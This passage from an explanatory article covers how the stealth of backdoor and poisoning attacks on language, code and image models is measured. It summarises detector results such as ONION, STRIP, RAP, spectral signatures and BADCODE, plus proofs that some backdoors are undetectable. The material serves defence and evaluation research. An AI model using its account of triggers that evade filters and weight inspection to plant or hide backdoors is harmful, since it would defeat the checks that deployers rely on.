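Researchers compare models under better conditions than almost any victim has. If they find no appreciable loss over many runs, a customer with one suspect model is unlikely to notice one. However, the true gap may be larger than the measured one, so the limit on what a victim could see is the far end of the measured gap's confidence interval. An operator with thousands of timed requests or training steps could notice a slowdown that a researcher missed by timing a single pair of runs.

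A comparison also shows only what a victim could detect in the quantities the researcher measured. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of interfaces with the difference in their accuracy. The correlation was moderate (R² = 0.39), and some pairs had almost the same accuracy but produced very different answers. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that a customer with a trusted copy of the model would find nothing by comparing the text.

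## Can an attack that matches the clean model's scores still be detected?

Often it can, because an attack may leave traces that test scores do not measure, such as odd examples in the training data, odd words in the inputs that trigger it, or unusual patterns inside the network. Some researchers therefore measure stealth by running detectors, programs built to find such traces, and reporting how often the detectors succeed.

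Backdoors that barely affect a model's accuracy can still differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted three backdoors in a classifier of film reviews. Each corrupted model came within 0.2 points of the clean model's accuracy, but a simple filter found the trigger of one backdoor in 99.96% of the reviews that contained it and the trigger of another in only 0.04%.

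### What detectors inspect

| What the detector inspects | Typical sign of an attack | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples with unnatural wording or wrong labels | The data curator |
| Inputs to the deployed model | A word that doesn't fit, or an answer that stays confident when the tester disturbs the input | The operator |
| Internal activations | Examples of one class that fall into two separate groups | Anyone with the weights and suspect examples |
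| Weights | A few neurons with an outsized influence on one class | Anyone with the weights |

Suppose an attacker labels some training images of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network learns to put them in the same class as real speed-limit signs, but it may use different neurons to recognise them. Activation clustering splits the examples in each class into two groups by their activations, the numbers that the network's neurons output for each example, and treats one group as suspect.

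The spectral signature method gives each example a score instead. It finds the direction v in which the activations of a class vary most, and computes

outlier score = [(activations of the example − class average) · v]²

It then removes the highest-scoring examples. In the original design, it removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples the tester expects, so the tester has to guess how many there are.

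Detectors that need only the weights often try to reconstruct the trigger. They search for a small change that pushes many inputs into the same class. If the change required for one class is much smaller than for the others, the model may have a backdoor targeting that class.

### Hits and false alarms

A detector usually gives each item a score, and the tester flags every item above some threshold. Two rates describe the result:

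true-positive rate = corrupted items flagged ÷ all corrupted items

false-positive rate = clean items flagged ÷ all clean items

A lower threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the first rate against the second for every possible threshold. A detector that flags items at random has equal rates at every threshold, so its curve is a diagonal line. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for a random detector and 1 for a perfect one.

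A filter's true-positive rate means little without its false-positive rate, and vice versa. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tested two input filters, STRIP and RAP, on four backdoors in text classifiers. STRIP wrongly rejected at most 6% of clean inputs, but it caught at most 7% of the inputs with a trigger. On news articles, RAP caught 99% of the inputs that contained one attack's trigger sentence, but it also rejected 75% of the ordinary articles. An attack paper that reported only STRIP's true-positive rate would make the attack look very stealthy, and one that reported only RAP's would make it look easy to catch.

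### When corrupted models are rare

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is corrupted, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are corrupted, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 2%, are corrupted.

The result depends heavily on how common corrupted models are:

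| Share of models that are corrupted | Corrupted models flagged, per 100,000 | Clean models flagged, per 100,000 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

When a detector is tested on equal numbers of clean and corrupted models, 95% of its alarms can be correct. If a company runs the same detector on every model it downloads, nearly all of the alarms may be false, because a much smaller share of those models is likely to be corrupted.

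The detector is still useful when corrupted models are rare. An alarm raises the probability that a model is corrupted from 0.1% to 1.9%, which may justify a test that takes more work, and a model that passes has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being corrupted. But the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half the alarms to be correct. A researcher would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

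False alarms do much less harm when the detector screens training examples. A developer who throws away 5% of the clean examples usually still has plenty. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents, which Souly and colleagues found sufficient at every model size they tested, a filter with a 95% true-positive rate would leave about 12.

### Equal accuracy, unequal detection

The filter that Yang and colleagues used works on the text that a user submits. It deletes each word in turn and measures the perplexity of what remains. If deleting a word makes the text much more predictable, the word probably didn't belong there. The filter flags the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity, and a detection counts as successful if the trigger is among them. (For a trigger sentence, more than half its words must be.)

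They called the share of successful detections the detection success rate. Their other new measure, the false triggered rate, is the share of inputs on which only part of the trigger sets off the backdoor. These are the results for film reviews:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Attack success rate | Detection success rate | False triggered rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.5% | | | |
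| Trigger is a rare word | 93.3% | 96.3% | 99.96% | Not measured |
| Trigger is a whole sentence | 93.4% | 96.0% | 0.04% | 63.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' own attack | 93.5% | 95.7% | 1.0% | 8.4% |

The three attacks score almost the same on the usual two measures, accuracy and attack success rate. An operator can easily filter out the rare-word trigger. The sentence trigger passes the filter, but ordinary users can set off the backdoor by accident. The sentence describes watching the film with friends at a cinema, and a shorter version that mentions only the friends worked 94% of the time, while the same words changed a clean model's answer about 7% of the time. A reviewer who happened to write those words would see a negative review classified as positive, or the reverse, and might complain.

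The 99.96% detection success rate shows that the rare word stands out from its neighbours, but not that an operator could tell which reviews contain a trigger. The filter flags 10% of the words in every text, so in a typical test review of about 230 words it flags about 23, whether or not there is a trigger.

Cui and colleagues tested a similar filter, ONION, on short film reviews. It reduced the success rate of a rare-word attack from 100% to 20.5%, but it also reduced a clean model's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 91.1% to 86.8%, a larger drop than most attacks in this literature cause.

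### Does the poisoned text look normal?

Cui and colleagues argue that the right test depends on what the attacker releases. If the attacker publishes a dataset, users can inspect it, so an evaluation should vary the share of poisoned examples and state whether their labels are correct. If the attacker publishes a finished model, users never see the poisoned training data.

They propose three measures for the poisoned texts themselves. The average increases in perplexity and in grammatical errors measure stealth. A similarity score, where 100 means identical meaning, measures validity, their term for whether the text keeps its meaning after the attacker changes it.

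The effect of an attack on perplexity varies greatly between datasets. Inserting rare words raised average perplexity by 413 on film reviews, by 1,374 on short posts from a hate-speech dataset, and by only 18 on news articles. An attack that rewrites sentences into a fixed grammatical pattern lowered perplexity by 167 on the film reviews but raised it by 635 on the news articles. The researcher's choice of dataset therefore affects which of the two attacks appears stealthier.

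Validity matters because a change in meaning can pass for a successful attack. If an attacker's rewriting turns a negative review into a vague one, even a clean model may call it positive. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, concluded that researchers had overestimated the stealthiest text attacks for this reason. They propose subtracting the clean model's rate:

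attack success rate difference = attack success rate on the corrupted model − attack success rate on a clean model

In experiments by Cui and colleagues, the grammatical-pattern attack succeeded on 86.1% of film reviews. When they removed every poisoned example and retrained the model, it still gave the attacker's answer 32.5% of the time. Subtracting that baseline leaves about 54 percentage points due to the backdoor.

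For large language models, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ELBA-Bench*, make a broader criticism. They say that existing benchmarks concentrate on attack success and neglect both performance on clean inputs and stealth. Their own benchmark covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models in more than 1,300 experiments. (Five of the attacks manipulate only what the model reads when in use, so they are not training-time attacks.) It has five main measures:

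- accuracy on clean inputs
- attack success rate
- false trigger rate
- how often the model refuses harmful requests
- how often it answers ordinary programming requests correctly

Two further measures, the changes in meaning and in perplexity that the trigger causes, describe stealth.

The false trigger rate distinguishes attacks that have similar clean accuracy. On a dataset of Twitter posts, two backdoored versions of Llama-2 7B scored 92.0% and 92.5% on clean inputs, and both attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. False triggers set off one backdoor in 10.5% of cases and the other in 99%. The lower figure may not reflect the backdoor at all, since a classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about 8% of ordinary posts. Subtracting a clean model's false trigger rate, as Shen and colleagues suggest for attack success, would show whether it does.

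Liu and colleagues found no trigger that was best for both effectiveness and stealth on every task. But they measured stealth only in the triggered text and did not run a detector on the finished models. They acknowledge that support for defences is lacking.

Some attack papers now treat stealth as a separate goal. *SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports a stealth score alongside attack success and clean accuracy. The score covers how normal the poisoned data and the triggered images appear to people and in statistical tests.

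### Looking at the weights

An attack can pass every inspection of its inputs and still be detectable in the network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested 12 common backdoor attacks against 17 defences. The attacks were designed either to use triggers that are hard to see in the input or to keep poisoned examples from forming a separate group in the activations. Defences that examined the weights could still counter them, because the attacks had created neurons that played a prominent role in the backdoor.

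Most of these attacks could fairly be called stealthy against the defences that existed when they were published. That description became less convincing when someone looked for signs of them in a new place. The paper then presents an attack meant to be harder to find in the weights as well, so its findings about detection may not hold for long.

### Human readers

People can also inspect the training data. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied models that find code matching a written request. Its attack, BADCODE, makes vulnerable code rank higher in the results. It changes one name in each poisoned piece of code, whereas an older attack inserts whole lines that do nothing. Both attacks hardly affected search quality on ordinary requests.

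They recruited six computer science undergraduates and taught three of them about backdoors in images and the other three about backdoors in text. For each attack, the students judged 100 pieces of code, 25 of them poisoned, and each group decided by majority vote. The group that had learned about text did better:

| Attack | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack, inserted lines | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
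| BADCODE, one trigger | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| BADCODE, several triggers | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The students detected the older attack almost perfectly. They did worse on BADCODE, but still better than chance. Judging from their precision and recall, they found 10 of the 25 poisoned pieces of code (a true-positive rate of 40%) and wrongly flagged 11 of the 75 clean ones (a false-positive rate of 15%). Their F-score was low, at 0.43, and flagging all 100 pieces would have given 0.40.

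The F-score also depends on how much of the code is poisoned. If only 5% had been poisoned, the same two rates would have given a precision of 0.13 and an F-score of 0.19. A real curator would face an even smaller share of poisoned code and would not have been told to look for a backdoor. The study is good evidence that BADCODE is harder to spot than the older attack, but because its participants were six students, it is weak evidence about how often experienced developers would notice it.

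Sun and colleagues also ran two detectors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, on the poisoned code. In 28 of 32 tests, the detectors flagged a larger share of the clean code than of the poisoned code, so random flagging would have worked better. The detectors did little better on the older attack, even though the students had spotted it almost every time. Someone who judged the older attack only by these two detectors would have called it stealthy.

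### How far do the results depend on the detector?

The failure of spectral signatures on code may be due as much to the settings as to the method. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 28 settings against nine attack scenarios. The settings that researchers usually copy were not the best in two thirds of the scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker poisoned 5% of the data with randomly varied lines of useless code. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones.

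The method can reach 4.29%, but a defender may not achieve that result. Le and colleagues measured the attack success rate for each setting, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. No single setting was best everywhere, although they found patterns that could guide a defender's choice.

They also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples that a detector removes, is a poor measure of how well it protects the model. This may be because all the attacks in their tests succeeded 100% of the time even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. If an attacker poisons 5% of the data and the detector removes 80% of the poisoned examples, about 1% of the data is still poisoned, which may be enough to plant the backdoor. Developers who screen their data therefore still need to test the finished model.

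How well a defence works also depends on the dataset. CUBE, a clustering method that Cui and colleagues developed, was the best overall of the five defences they applied to training data. It cut the success rate of a rare-word attack from 100% to 0.7% on news articles, but the same attack still succeeded 100% of the time on the hate speech dataset.

Researchers have many defences to test an attack against. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of attacks and defences tested under common conditions, includes 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports 11,492 evaluations of attacks against defences. An author who wants an attack to look stealthy could select a few detectors that miss it. Reporting that an attack was undetected therefore means little unless the paper names the detectors and their settings and shows that the same detectors can catch some other attack. Even then, a detector developed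 later may catch the attack.

Comparing scores avoids some of these problems. It requires one clean model and a test set, and other researchers can reproduce the result, a difference in percentage points, years later without the detectors of the time. Customers will also keep checking accuracy. However, the comparison can only detect differences in the chosen scores. Adding scores for each class or a measure of calibration can detect more differences, but would not have exposed the rare word in the film reviews, because ordinary test reviews need not contain it.

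A corrupted model can even score higher than the clean one, as some sponge-poisoned networks did. Le and colleagues trained models to write short descriptions of code and scored the output against human descriptions. On clean test data, the clean model scored 17.7. With 1% of the data poisoned, the three backdoored models scored 18.7, 18.5 and 16.5, so a developer who chose the model with the highest score would have picked a backdoored one.

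### What "undetectable" means in theory

Detectors keep improving, so it is natural to ask whether they could eventually find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under common assumptions in cryptography, they cannot. Their definition covers every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In terms of the two error rates, a backdoor is undetectable if

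|true-positive rate − false-positive rate| is negligible for every efficient test

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows, where n is roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. Every efficient detector's ROC curve would lie practically on the diagonal.

Efficient tests for a backdoor include flagging models with accuracy below 95%, comparing the scores for each class, and measuring calibration. A model with an undetectable backdoor passes all of them, because any reliable difference from a clean model would reveal the backdoor. A model that matches the clean model's score has passed only one test and may fail others, so matching scores is far weaker evidence than a proof of undetectability.

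Their results differ in what the tester may see:

| What the tester sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to any inputs the tester chooses | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Weights and training data | Models trained with random Fourier features | The Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard |
| Weights and training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | The Sparse PCA problem is hard |

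A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Software companies use signatures to prove that an update is genuine. In the first result, the backdoor reacts only to inputs that carry the equivalent of a valid signature. A tester without the key could not find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if they could query both.

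The other two results hold even against a tester who can read the weights, but only for methods in which the network's first layer consists of random numbers. The supplier uses the correct data and training procedure and tampers only with these numbers. To find the backdoor, the tester would have to tell them from truly random ones. In one result, this is as hard as the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which involves finding a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction in noisy data. In the other, it is as hard as Sparse PCA, which involves finding a few quantities that vary together among many that don't. Cryptographers and computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves either problem in general, but nobody has proved it.

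This kind of tampering can also go undetected in an audit that repeats the training run. If the auditor reuses the supplier's random numbers, the repeated run will reproduce the backdoor and the supplier will appear honest. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

The proofs show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that the attacks in use are undetectable. The stronger guarantee does not cover the deep networks behind current image classifiers and chatbots, whose layers all change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues also think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail their definition of undetectability, because spectral methods can find many of them.

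Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The question is whether a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The argument is short:

1. The attacker labels a number of examples as triggers or non-triggers and trains a model on them.
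2. If the attack works, the model has learned to tell triggers from other inputs, apart from a small share of errors.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well.

So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way either. Kaneko tested two rules based on a secret key, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together with the easier rule, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

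This does not contradict the proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the random numbers or the model itself. The defender in Kaneko's argument already has examples of the trigger, for instance from investigating an earlier incident. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from discovering that a model has a backdoor. Most customers have never seen the trigger, so they would still have to discover the backdoor first.
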